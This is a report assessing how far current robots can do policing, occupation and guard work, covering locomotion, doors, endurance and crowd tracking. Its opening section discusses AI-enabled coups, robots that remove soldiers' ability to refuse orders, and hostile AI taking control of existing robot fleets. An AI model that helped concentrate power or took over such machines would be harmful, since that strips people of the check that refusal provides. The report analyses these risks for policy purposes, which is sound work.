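# How ready general-purpose robots are for policing, occupation and guard work

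## What policing, occupation and guard work would ask of a robot

Police officers, occupying soldiers and guards all control what other people do in a place by being there, by giving orders and, when orders fail, by using force. The work takes many people because a street corner, a prison wing or a road into a city may need someone on it at all hours. Police forces, armies and private companies have recently handed small parts of it to mobile robots. Some walk on two or four legs, others roll on wheels or tracks, and many depend on a remote operator who watches their cameras or steers them. An *enforcement task* is one piece of this work, such as patrolling a street, searching a house or arresting someone. How many of these tasks robots can do, and how reliably, is a political question as well as an engineering one, because the people who do the work now can refuse to do it.

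### The check that refusal provides

Governments depend on police, intelligence services and armies to hold power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence step by step, describes two ways this dependence restrains them. A government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population its forces come from, and those forces can refuse orders, either as whole organisations or as individuals.

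Police and soldiers often refuse orders without saying so. Nennstiel (2025), writing on how resistance movements deal with the police and troops sent against them, includes covert disobedience as well as open disobedience. During the movement that ousted Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, police who were ordered by radio to shoot at protesters marching on Belgrade did nothing. One of them found the decision easy because his children were in the crowd, according to Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017). Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, count such shirking as defection, along with desertion, and report that defection substantially raises a non-violent campaign's chance of success. A campaign's success may also cause some of the defection, since officers have less reason to obey a regime that is visibly losing.

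The philosopher Hannah Arendt drew a general rule from this dependence: "No government exclusively based on the means of violence has ever existed." Even a ruler who governs by torture needs the continued cooperation of secret police and informers. Arendt allowed one exception, "robot soldiers", which would let one person destroy at the push of a button. Roger Berkowitz points out in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) that someone must still build, program and maintain the machines, but he thinks electricians and programmers can justify their jobs to themselves far more easily than people who arrest and kill dissenters.

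The most developed recent version of the argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson explains that a head of state who wants to break free of courts and legislature today needs many helpers. In the United States, he argues, the military would be very unlikely to help, because its members are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. If robots could fully replace soldiers, which Davidson calls the most extreme case, their loyalty would depend on whoever set their instructions. He thinks current law might allow the government to program them to follow only the head of state.

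The robots would not have to replace everyone, either. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, argues that a coup succeeds once soldiers expect it to, since few want to fight on the losing side. A tenth of the forces might therefore be enough if the rest did nothing. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, likewise notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the others not to intervene.

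Keeping order is a different job from taking power, though. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society would not cooperate with it. A few hundred robots might hold a palace and a radio station for a night, but to police a hostile population for years, a regime needs ordinary enforcement tasks done in thousands of places. The robots' abilities matter most for these tasks.

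The robots themselves might refuse some orders. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the AI company Anthropic asks its model Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse such work as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) leaves open whether military AI systems can permit human disobedience of the kind that, in its account, helped to prevent nuclear war. A ruler who controls the robots' software can presumably choose a more obedient model, so a robot's refusal is only as strong a check as the rules on who may supply and alter that software.

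### The sceptical reply

All of this assumes working robots, and in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that they are close. Lee argues that robots now dance well because dancing is mostly physics, while picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force and a sense of touch that robot hands lack. He adds that a prototype that runs for an hour or two and needs repair after a few days is far from matching a human body, which works for decades. He also gives the example of Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed about to spread everywhere six years earlier. The robots worked and the company grew, but they still are not everywhere. Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, similarly expects AI to spread through armed forces with more difficulty in physical autonomous systems than in intelligence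 analysis and decision support.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, answers that today's humanoids are of little use mainly because they have poor "brains", which Cotra believes was also true of self-driving cars. Factories already make the bodies by the thousand, so if Cotra is right, a large fleet of mediocre robots could become capable without new hardware. RAND, another American research institute, similarly warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from embodying hostile AI. The disagreement relates to Moravec's paradox, the old observation that reasoning is easier to automate than movement and perception.

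Cotra and Lee are debating whether AI could run mines, power plants and chip factories with no people left alive, which is a much higher bar than guard work. A regime has human mechanics, so it can use a robot that needs the workshop every week, provided the robot does its job in between. By Berkowitz's reasoning, the mechanics are less likely to refuse orders than riot police are. Lee's point about hands is harder to answer.

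### Ten tasks

Enforcement work can require a robot to travel on legs or wheels, understand what it sees, act with its hands, exercise judgment, and work for long periods. Tasks differ greatly in which of these abilities they need and in the consequences of a mistake.

| Task | Abilities it needs most | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a place | Eyes, endurance | A missed intruder, or a false alarm that wastes a guard's time |
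| Patrol a route | Legs or wheels, eyes, endurance | A gap in coverage, a fall, a collision with a passer-by |
| Identify a person | Eyes, judgment about doubtful matches | Police stop the wrong person, or a wanted one walks past |
| Warn someone | Eyes, a voice, judgment about who is breaking which rule | Usually little: people ignore the robot or take offence |
| Pursue someone | Fast legs, eyes that keep hold of one person among many | The suspect escapes, or the robot runs into a bystander |
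| Enter and search a building | Legs for stairs, hands for doors and cupboards, judgment about threats | A missed weapon, a wrecked robot, a dead occupant |
| Restrain a person | Hands and arms with finely controlled force, balance, judgment about when to stop | Broken bones or suffocation, or an escape |
| Escort a person | Legs at a human pace, eyes, hands if the person resists | An escape, or an injury on the way |
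| Guard prisoners | Endurance, eyes, hands for doors and fights, judgment about illness and distress | An escape, a riot, a death that nobody notices in time |
| Hold a checkpoint against a crowd | All five at once, within seconds | Shots fired at harmless people, or the loss of the post |

In the first four tasks the robot mostly senses and speaks, and a person can usually correct a mistake before anyone is harmed. Police have tried robots in these tasks. In Shanghai, a humanoid called Xiao Hu has told pedestrians to stop at red lights and made hand signals, according to Built In's *Brace Yourself, Robot Cops May Be Coming to a Police Force*. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes Chinese police robots that patrol public places, scan faces for wanted people and follow anyone they identify until officers arrive. The pursuit is slow, and the officers make the arrest.

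Lawfare also mentions robots that knock suspects over or fire a net at them. This immobilises a suspect for a while, but someone still has to untangle them, handcuff them and lead them to a van. Restraining a person is harder than Lee's example of picking up an object without crushing it, because the person resists, and the force needed to stop them escaping without killing them changes from one moment to the next.

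A robot with poor hands can still control a road or a prison yard by threatening to shoot, because a mounted gun needs no fingers. This risks hurting the wrong person, so the difficulty of the task depends partly on who bears the consequences of errors. A city police department that injures a bystander may face a court and an angry council. An occupying army or a dictator may care much less, and could find a crude armed robot good enough for a checkpoint where no democratic police force would accept it. But even a brutal regime needs a robot that can physically restrain people if it wants to arrest them alive.

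### Bodies, and who controls them

Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) divides a robot into sensors, control systems that turn the readings into actions, structural materials and a power source. These parts can go into different bodies. A *humanoid* has two arms and a human-like upper body, usually on two legs but sometimes on wheels. It appeals for enforcement because buildings, cars and handcuffs suit people with hands. A *quadruped*, or robot dog, has four legs and can cope with steps and rough ground, but without an added arm it can only look, speak, push or carry. New York's police use one called Digidog to examine suspicious packages. A *ground robot* is an uncrewed vehicle on wheels or tracks. It can carry heavy loads and needs no power to stay upright, though stairs and rubble may stop it. Lee's remark about industry, that a simpler machine can often do 90% of a job more cheaply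 than a humanoid, probably applies to patrol and watching too, but less to searching a fourth-floor flat.

A robot's body type doesn't determine who controls it. *Teleoperation* means that a person controls the robot's movements from a distance. Stanford's review counts teleoperated surgical robots as robots without AI, since a surgeon makes every decision. *Autonomy* means that the robot perceives, decides and acts without a person controlling it. Most real systems are autonomous in only some of those steps, so calling a robot "autonomous" tells a reader little unless the steps are specified. A quadruped may keep its own balance while an operator steers. A patrol robot may drive its route alone and call a guard when it detects something. Some drones in eastern Ukraine go further, according to itcanthink's *Automating the Kill Chain*. Once given a soldier or vehicle as a target, they lock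 on, pursue it and strike it by themselves.

A teleoperated robot still depends on a person who can refuse orders. The operator may be in another room or another country, but still sees the crowd on a screen and decides whether to obey. Distance may make obedience easier, because an operator hundreds of kilometres away risks no injury and is less likely to have children among the marchers. A ruler could also hire foreigners for the job. The robots would still need the rest of the organisation behind them, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that uncrewed vehicles bring heavy new demands for training and logistics.

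Software could later replace the human operators of teleoperated robots. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a future "powerful AI" that has no body of its own but can control existing robots through a computer. A police force that buys teleoperated robots today would then already own machines that such an AI could control.

### Two calculations

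A robot that does well in a demonstration can still be useless on duty, because real tasks are long chains of steps. If a task has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, then the whole task succeeds with probability

*P* = *p*ⁿ

Suppose that searching a flat takes 20 steps, such as reaching the door, turning the handle and crossing the threshold. A robot that succeeds at each step 96% of the time completes the search 44% of the time. At 99% per step it completes 82% of searches, and at 99.9% it completes 98%. Longer tasks lower the completion rate even for very reliable robots. At 99.9% per step, a robot completes a 200-step task 82% of the time.

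The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is a simplification. If failures cluster, for example on wet nights, more runs finish without a fault than the formula gives, but the robot fails more often on those nights. Second attempts change the result more. If the robot notices each failure and can retry once with the same odds, a 96% step becomes a 99.84% step, and the 20-step search succeeds 97% of the time. This applies to steps the robot can repeat, such as trying a door handle, but it will seldom get a second grip on a prisoner who has broken free and run.

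The other calculation concerns numbers. *Duty cycle* is the share of time a robot can work before it must charge, cool or undergo routine service. *Availability* is the share of the fleet in working order at a given time. To keep one post filled round the clock, an operator needs on average

robots per post = 1 ÷ (duty cycle × availability)

If a robot works for two hours and then charges for two, its duty cycle is 0.5. In a fleet with an availability of 0.8, keeping one post filled would then take 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 robots, or 250 for a hundred posts. These inputs are assumed, although two hours is the upper end of the battery life in Lee's illustration. Quick battery swaps that raised the duty cycle to 0.95 would cut the requirement to about 1.3 robots per post. If the duty cycle stayed at 0.5 but half the fleet were always in the workshop, each post would need 4 robots.

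A week has 168 hours, so staffing one guard post around the clock takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness. If every robot on duty needs its own teleoperator, the post still takes 4.2 operators, plus mechanics, and a ruler has as many people who might refuse orders as with human guards. If one person can supervise ten working robots, the post needs only 0.42 operators. The number of robots one person can supervise depends on how often they get stuck and need help, and therefore on their success rate at each step.

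## Stairs, doors and rubble: from the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge to today's legged robots

In June 2015 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the finals of its Robotics Challenge in Pomona, California. It had started the contest because rescuers at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 lacked useful robots. Nine people controlled the fourth-placed robot during its tasks, according to The Robot Report. The finals are still a good baseline for legged robots because the competing teams did not control the test.

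### The 2015 finals

Twenty-three teams took part. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks on onboard power, according to *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015), an official US defence account. The tasks were to drive a car, get out of it, open a door and walk through, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power drill, do a surprise task such as moving a plug between sockets, get past rubble and climb stairs.

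DARPA also deliberately degraded the radio link to encourage teams to let the robots act for themselves under supervision (Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues, *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, 2017). The operators sat about 400 metres away. A slow link of 9,600 bits per second, about a sixth of the speed of a dial-up modem, stayed open for commands. A fast link carried images back from the robot, but once the robot was indoors, this link opened for only one second at a time, between blackouts of up to 30 seconds. The blackouts grew shorter during a run and stopped after 45 minutes, according to *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals* by IWL, the firm that supplied the equipment. Robots often stood motionless for minutes waiting for a better connection (The New York Times, *Korean Robot Makers Walk Off With $2 Million Prize*, 2015).

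Three teams completed all eight tasks. The South Korean team KAIST won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds with DRC-Hubo, a humanoid that could kneel and roll on wheels in its knees, which made it much more stable, according to IEEE Spectrum. The American institute IHMC came second in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, Science News reported. The third robot, CHIMP, ran on tracks and finished after falling, getting up and sliding back down the stairs twice.

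Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again, according to *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, who wrote the paper, belonged to one of the teams and collected the other teams' explanations. They found no falls caused by moving too fast. Operators made many of the mistakes, and all of the top six teams had at least one serious operator error. Small surprises also caused a lot of trouble. KAIST had difficulty with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and one robot fell after its estimate of the ground height was off by 4 cm. No robot held the stair rail or steadied itself on a door frame.

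In a separate paper, *No Falls, No Resets*, Atkeson and colleagues describe the cautious method their own team used to avoid falls, which succeeded. When software detected that the robot, a Boston Dynamics Atlas, was about to lose its balance, it froze the robot so that a remote operator could sort out the problem. The team's first run took all but about 30 seconds of the hour allowed. The robot also broke down every few hours or days.

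Every robot in the contest was partly teleoperated and partly autonomous. The robots generally balanced and planned their steps themselves, while people marked the handle or valve in an image and corrected the footsteps if necessary.

### How robots learned to walk

In 2015, engineers mostly wrote equations for each movement, using a simplified model of the robot's physics. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) describes two later changes that made this unnecessary.

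One advance was a better electric motor, of a kind pioneered by Sangbae Kim at MIT, which began to replace heavy hydraulics in about 2016. These motors yield when the leg hits something, and their current is nearly proportional to the force they produce, so they also serve as force sensors. Kim points out that people had tried trial-and-error learning on robots before, but with conventional motors "the robot just breaks" whenever a learned movement goes wrong.

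The other change was to train a *policy*, a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements, inside a simulator. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, give a recent example with a humanoid that has 23 powered joints. Fifty times a second, their network receives the joint positions and body tilt from the last 0.08 seconds, a coarse depth image of the ground and a commanded speed and direction. It puts out one number *a* for each joint, which sets a target angle:

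target = default angle + *s* × *a*, where *s* = 0.25 × (maximum motor torque ÷ stiffness)

The policy chooses a target position for each joint, and the motor then behaves roughly like a spring, pulling the joint towards the target with a force that depends on how far away it is. If the joint is at its default angle, *a* = 1 produces a quarter of the motor's maximum torque. When a foot lands on a step earlier than expected, the leg gives a little instead of ramming the step.

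At first the simulated robot falls over almost at once. The training program awards points for following the commanded speed and deducts them for sliding feet, hard impacts and touching the ground with anything but a foot. It then adjusts the network to make the better-scoring actions more likely, and repeats this over a huge number of attempts. In *RPL*, Zhang, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran more than 16,000 simulated robots at once, for 12 hours per type of terrain. Their first networks were given an exact map of the ground, which a real robot never has. They then trained a single network to copy the first ones using only simulated camera images with noise, delays and missing data.

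Every simulator gets some of the physics wrong, so developers also vary the physics. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a door-opening policy called DoorMan with variations in door size, handle position and resistance, hinge damping, surfaces and lighting. If a policy can cope with thousands of different doors, a real door is likely to fall within the range it can handle. A version trained without any variation in appearance opened 5% of the doors that had to be pulled, compared with 81% for the version trained with full variation.

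Finally, the developers copy the network onto the real robot, usually without further training. This is a demanding case of *transfer*, which means succeeding with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training.

Walking suits this method because, as the robotics executive Brian Machado told Understanding AI (2026), "the floor doesn't do anything." Concrete responds to a foot in much the same way every time, while a bag or a sleeve changes shape when a robot grips it. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) adds that small position errors seldom matter when a robot crosses a room, and that navigation transfers from simulation to reality more reliably than object handling does.

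Stairs leave a legged robot less room for error than flat floors do. The humanoid that Zhang and colleagues used has feet 21 cm long, and some of the steps in their test were only 22 cm deep. In *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025), Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, argues that a person on stairs uses vision to correct every step, which a robot doing a backflip on a flat floor does not need to do.

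### Results on stairs and broken ground

Quadrupeds could handle stairs and rough ground before humanoids could. Videos from 2015 show Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot trotting up stairs and recovering from kicks. Open Robotics' *Media Day at DARPA SubT Challenge Urban Circuit* describes Spot climbing a staircase in 2020 during a DARPA contest for underground and urban exploration. Learned policies then let quadrupeds cross rougher ground. Takahiro Miki's team at ETH Zurich sent one on an hour-long hike in the Alps, which it finished in the time recommended for human walkers. Xuxin Cheng's team at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small one to jump onto obstacles twice its height and across gaps twice its length. A humanoid has to place each foot precisely, but a quadruped's four feet give it a wide base, so it can sometimes cross stairs and kerbs without seeing them, as Zhang and colleagues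 note.

Humanoids have caught up quickly since 2025. Three 2026 papers, *STEP*, *RPL* and *Hiking in the Wild*, counted repeated trials on real robots.

| Test on a real humanoid | Source | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor stairs, 20 cm high | Lyu and colleagues | 20 of 20 |
| 15 cm stairs, up and down, walking backwards | Lyu and colleagues | 20 of 20 |
| Platform, 40 cm high | Lyu and colleagues | 20 of 20 |
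| Stepping stones | Lyu and colleagues | 20 of 20 |
| Gap, 70 cm wide | Lyu and colleagues | 18 of 20 |
| Stairs, upwards | *Hiking in the Wild* | 10 of 10 |
| Stairs, downwards | *Hiking in the Wild* | 10 of 10 |
| 50-metre course with a slope, stairs and stepping stones | Zhang and colleagues | 6 of 10 |

Other teams filmed longer climbs but gave no success rate. In *FastStair* (2026), a full-size humanoid called Oli ran up 33 steps at the Canton Tower in Guangzhou within 12 seconds, taking two at a time. In *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion with Real-Time Under-Base Terrain Reconstruction* (2025), the same robot model managed a patch of loose gravel and a spiral staircase unlike any in its training. A humanoid also climbed 33 outdoor steps without support in *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026).

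This is a huge improvement on 2015, but the trial counts are small. If a robot fails on a fraction *f* of staircases, its chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − *f*)²⁰, which stays above 5% until *f* reaches about 14%. So a robot that succeeds 20 times out of 20 could be excellent or quite poor. Even a 1% failure rate would be a problem for a guard robot, because one that climbs 50 flights a night would avoid failure on only about 60% of nights. Three of the six people who wrote *STEP* work for Noetix, which makes the robot they tested.

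The longer course is probably a better guide to patrol work, because one misstep anywhere ended the run. In simulation, the policy that Zhang and colleagues trained completed a similar course 10 times out of 10 in each direction. On the real robot it succeeded 6 times out of 10, with and without a 2 kg load. Two runs ended on the stepping stones and one at the side edge of the stairs, and in another the swinging load upset the robot's balance. The test courses also consisted mostly of solid blocks, while real rubble shifts underfoot.

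All of these policies need information about the ground ahead. When Lyu and colleagues froze the depth camera's image in simulation, their robot still climbed every staircase and got down 84.5% of them, but it never crossed a gap or a set of stepping stones. Covering the lens with a coat or paint might have a similar effect. Losing the radio link matters much less than it did in 2015, since the robot in *RPL* ran its policy on an onboard computer. The policy automates balance and foot placement, but a person or another program still has to supply the speed and direction.

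Running has improved even faster than climbing. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58. A year earlier, the fastest robot had needed more than 20 seconds. But in March 2026, Quanta asked two leading engineers whether their best-known humanoids could handle any set of stairs or doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics answered, "Not reliably." Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, said, "I don't think it's totally solved."

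There is no real contradiction, because a running track is flat, dry and the same for all 100 metres, while the question was about *any* stairs or doorway. The perfect scores that Lyu and colleagues published eight months later weaken the doubt about stairs somewhat, but they come from two step heights in a test setting. Police would meet wet steps, missing steps and steps with people on them.

### Doors

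Doors are harder than stairs because they push against the robot. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, Penco and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into three phases. The robot must first stand close enough to reach the handle without blocking the door's swing. It must then operate the handle and hold the door open against a spring. Finally, it must walk through a narrow frame while the door presses on it from the side.

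The IHMC group, the runner-up in 2015, now has a humanoid that passes through a push door in 34 seconds. The robot perceives the door and acts by itself, but it follows a sequence of actions that an expert wrote in advance. For an unfamiliar kind of door, an expert needed less than two hours of active work to build a sequence from scratch and get the robot through autonomously for the first time. That is manageable for a guard robot that uses the same 20 doors every night, but it would be far too slow for a police raid on an unfamiliar building.

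DoorMan's learned policy is closer to what a raid would need. It got through real doors it had not trained on 83% of the time, compared with 80% for expert teleoperators and 60% for novices using the same robot. It was also 23% to 32% faster than the human operators. Each trial began with the robot one metre from the door and roughly facing it, and all three types of door were unlocked and opened with a handle or bar. A search team would also meet locked doors and doors blocked by furniture. By the formula for chains of steps, a robot that cannot retry and succeeds at 83% of doors gets through five in a row only 39% of the time. Calvert and colleagues note that DoorMan processes its camera images on a computer outside the robot, so this robot would still depend on a radio link.

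Even expert teleoperators with more than three months of full-time practice failed at one door in five, so putting a police officer in a virtual-reality headset does not solve the problem. A better interface might, since the experts were using whole-body controls that Xue and colleagues call unintuitive.

Wheeled robots have a longer record in occupied buildings. Schulze and colleagues ran a one-armed wheeled robot in a care home and a university office building, where it carried items and messages, opened closed doors and rode the lifts. It completed 88.6% of 79 runs at one site and 80% of 40 runs at the other, according to a longer version of Calvert's work, also titled *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026). The robot failed this often even though nobody in those buildings was trying to keep it out.

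### Batteries, heat and breakdowns

Rivière and Denain estimate that the best quadrupeds run for about two hours on a battery, while wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours. Humanoids can overheat before their batteries run down. The Unitree G1, which Zhang and colleagues used, is one of the most common humanoids in the world. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that a year or two earlier, it could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for about five minutes and then had to rest for 30 to 60 minutes. After design improvements, operators now get 5 to 15 minutes of work followed by 10 minutes of rest. The successful runs in *RPL* lasted only about two minutes each, so they did not test this limit.

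The formula for staffing a post shows what the rest periods cost. Five minutes of work and ten of rest give a duty cycle of 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33, and fifteen minutes of work gives 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6. If 80% of the fleet is in working order, as in the earlier example, one post needs

1 ÷ (0.33 × 0.8) ≈ 3.8 robots at worst, and 1 ÷ (0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 2.1 at best.

Each post would have needed between 9 and 16 of the older G1. Rivière and Denain price a G1 at $13,500, and at that price the robots for each post would now cost roughly $28,000 to $51,000. A government could easily afford that. The changeovers would be more of a nuisance, because a new robot would have to take over every 5 to 15 minutes, or 96 to 288 times a day.

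These figures come from active work. A robot that mostly watches a corridor would probably heat up more slowly, and a quadruped can lie down. It is unclear how far the problem extends beyond Unitree. Understanding AI points out that Unitree builds cheaply, and that outsiders know much more about its robots than about its competitors' because so many researchers buy from Unitree.

Some faults show up only after long use. Agility Robotics found that several of its humanoids had begun to fall whenever they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had slowly bent over thousands of steps until crouching pulled a cable loose, and standing up pushed it back in. A hundred laboratory trials would be unlikely to reveal such a fault. In a large fleet of identical robots, it could disable many of them within the same few weeks, which would make the assumed availability of 80% much too high.

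Legged robots are also more dangerous when they lose power. Most humanoids have to balance actively, so if the motors stop, the robot falls onto whatever is beside it. The usual emergency stop cuts the power and can therefore injure someone nearby. Agility keeps its working humanoids in enclosures away from people and plans to operate them outside the enclosures with software that slows or stops them when someone comes close. This makes sense in a warehouse, but at a police line protesters could stop the robots by walking up to them.

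A police force could switch that software off and accept the injuries, as an occupying army might. It could also buy lighter robots, like 1X's soft-bodied home humanoid. These do less harm when they fall but would presumably be easier to push over, and even 1X is keeping families with young children out of its first home trials. Wheeled robots avoid the problem, but they can't follow people up stairs.

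## Following one person through a dense crowd: the tests and their scores

To identify, pursue or escort someone in a crowd, a robot has to find that person among everyone else. The main obstacle is *occlusion*, where one person or object hides another from the camera.

### From a camera image to a name

Most systems work in four steps. First, a neural network called a detector draws a box around every person it finds in a video frame. The boxes have no identities yet.

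A second program, the tracker, links the boxes from one frame to the next. It typically estimates each person's speed, predicts where their box will appear next, and pairs the predictions with the new boxes to minimize the total mismatch. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (2026) tests several additions to this method, such as correcting for camera movement and comparing people's appearance.

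Appearance matters most in the third step, re-identification. When someone reappears after half a minute behind a kiosk, a prediction from their old speed is useless, so the software has to recognise them. *CLIFT* (Devchich, Akhtyamov and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this, using a laser scanner instead of a camera. A network represents each person as a set of 128 numbers. It is trained to produce similar sets for two views of the same person and dissimilar sets for different people. If a new set is close enough to a stored one, the person keeps their old label. Otherwise the tracker treats them as someone new.

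Finally, the system compares the person's face, or sometimes the way the person walks, with a watchlist. A street robot that only has to detect someone crossing at a red light can skip this step.

Errors carry over from one step to the next. Suppose the software correctly recognises a wanted man at the ticket barrier, but the tracker then confuses him with the man beside him. The wanted man's name is then attached to the wrong person, and the police stop an innocent passenger.

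### Two tests and four scores

Two public tests show how much the camera's position matters. *MOT20* (Dendorfer, Rezatofighi and colleagues, 2020) contains eight videos of three very crowded places, about nine minutes in total, filmed by cameras that look down on the crowd. Each video averages between 46 and 195 pedestrians in view. *JRDB* (Martín, Patel and colleagues, 2019) contains 64 minutes recorded from JackRabbot, a human-sized wheeled robot, in the cafés, corridors and plazas of a university campus. Its busiest scenes have more than 200 people in view.

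A camera on a mast can see over the front row of a crowd, but the front row blocks a robot's view of the people behind it. *TPT-Bench* (Ye, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference using two datasets. In MOT20, filmed from raised cameras, the average person is out of sight for 1.5 of 20.5 seconds, or 7% of the time. In JRDB, filmed from a robot, the average person is out of sight for 11.5 of 65.7 seconds, or 18% of the time, and disappears four times. A robot also stands so close to people that it often sees only part of a body.

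Researchers score trackers in several ways, and the choice matters a great deal for police work. An *identity switch* occurs when the tracker gives a person a different label from the one they had before. *MOTA* adds these switches to the other errors:

MOTA = 1 − (missed people + false detections + identity switches) ÷ (true number of people), with every count summed over all frames

*IDF1* lets each label stand for only one person throughout the video and measures how often the labels are then right. *HOTA*, according to *HOTA* (2020), balances finding people against keeping their identities:

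HOTA = √(detection score × association score), averaged over 19 levels of strictness about where the box must be

Suppose two men walk towards each other, each visible for 100 frames. The tracker places a perfect box around each man in every frame, but it swaps their labels when they pass halfway through.

- MOTA is 1 − (0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 200 = 99%.
- IDF1 is 50%, because each label is on the right man for only half of the frames.
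- For HOTA, the detection score is 1. The association score divides the 50 frames in which a man and his label agree by those 50, plus 50 in which he has the other label, plus 50 in which his label is on the other man. That gives 1/3, so HOTA is √(1 × 1/3) = 58%.

A police robot using this tracker would follow the wrong man for half of the video, even though the tracker's MOTA is 99%. IDF1 and HOTA are much better measures of how well a tracker can follow one person.

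### The results in 2025 and 2026

On MOT20, *FC-Track* (2026) reports a HOTA of 65.7. An online listing, *Multi-Object Tracking on MOT20*, gives 66.4 for a tracker from August 2024, so scores on this test seem to have levelled off. *PI-MOT* (2026) scores a little lower but gives a full count of its errors. On JRDB, Devchich and colleagues lead the ranking for laser scanners, and *CylindTrack* (Deng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the better results with cameras.

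| Test | Tracker | HOTA | IDF1 | MOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOT20, from above | *FC-Track* | 65.7 | 80.9 | 77.5 |
| MOT20, from above | *PI-MOT* | 62.5 | 76.6 | 73.8 |
| JRDB, robot's laser scanner | Devchich and colleagues | 38.6 | 38.0 | 42.6 |
| JRDB, robot's cameras | Deng and colleagues | 31.1 | 34.3 | 31.2 |

The two tests differ in more than camera height, and the laser results use three-dimensional boxes, which are harder to place. Still, the gap in scores is very large, and it is in the direction one would expect from the occlusion figures.

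Most of the remaining errors on MOT20 are pedestrians the software fails to detect. The tracker in *PI-MOT* missed 108,792 of about 517,000 pedestrian boxes, or 21%, and made 1,147 identity switches. The test videos last only three minutes, and the switches average roughly one for every 18 seconds that a pedestrian is on screen. At that rate, a five-minute pursuit would involve about 17 switches. There would probably be fewer for a suspect in plain view, since switches tend to happen where people overlap.

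Keeping identities is a bigger problem on JRDB. The tracker that Devchich and colleagues built switched identities 21,757 times, about 12 times for each person in the test recordings, and assigned 8,921 labels to roughly 1,800 people. A looser matching threshold would reduce the number of labels, but Devchich and colleagues still list re-identifying people after they have been fully hidden from view as an unsolved problem.

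Their HOTA of 38.6 may also be too high. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, found that JRDB's official software inflates scores by overstating how well three-dimensional boxes overlap. When they corrected the error and gave seven trackers the same detections, HOTA ranged from 24.3 to 29.7.

The researchers also tested what happens when the detector loses someone. After one second without a detection, the best tracker still had the right person in the right place in 45% of cases, while most of the others managed less than 1%. For a pursuit, it may matter more whether the tracker recovers the person afterwards. After gaps of about 1.5 seconds, the best tracker reassigned the original label to 70% of people. But a robot with a 70% chance of recovering the person after each gap would get through ten gaps only about 3% of the time (0.7^10). These trackers mostly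 relied on position and movement, so one that also recognised clothing should do better.

It is unclear whether better detection or better identity tracking would help more. Devchich and colleagues blame unstable identities, and their tracker scores 13 HOTA points higher than an older one that uses the same detector. But when Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados gave their own tracker the true identities and movements of the people it detected, its score rose by less than 4 points, to 33.3. With their detector, at least, most of the shortfall must come from people it missed or located inaccurately.

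A dense crowd seems to hurt tracking more than a shaking camera does. For *OmniTrack++*, Luo and colleagues (2025) recorded video from a robot dog, whose gait tilts and bounces the camera and blurs the picture. Their method reached a HOTA of 36.1 on this video but 27.0 on JRDB, where the robot rolls smoothly on wheels. The robot-dog recordings contain about 10 people each, while those in JRDB contain about 67.

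The robot must also track the person quickly enough to follow them. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados ran the trackers on a small computer of the kind robots carry, and several fell below 10 updates a second in crowded scenes. A police force could send the video to a larger computer elsewhere, but the robot would then need a good radio link.

### Picking one target and staying with them

Police usually want to track one person in a crowd rather than everyone in it, and they can use all their computing power on that person. *TPT-Bench* comes closest to testing this. Students pushed a cart with a panoramic camera 72 cm above the ground, about the height of a mobile robot's, and followed a fellow student through canteens, markets and metro stations at busy times. The 48 recordings last almost seven minutes on average. In a typical recording, the target disappears from view 45 times, for a total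 of 65 seconds. Some targets change clothes on the way.

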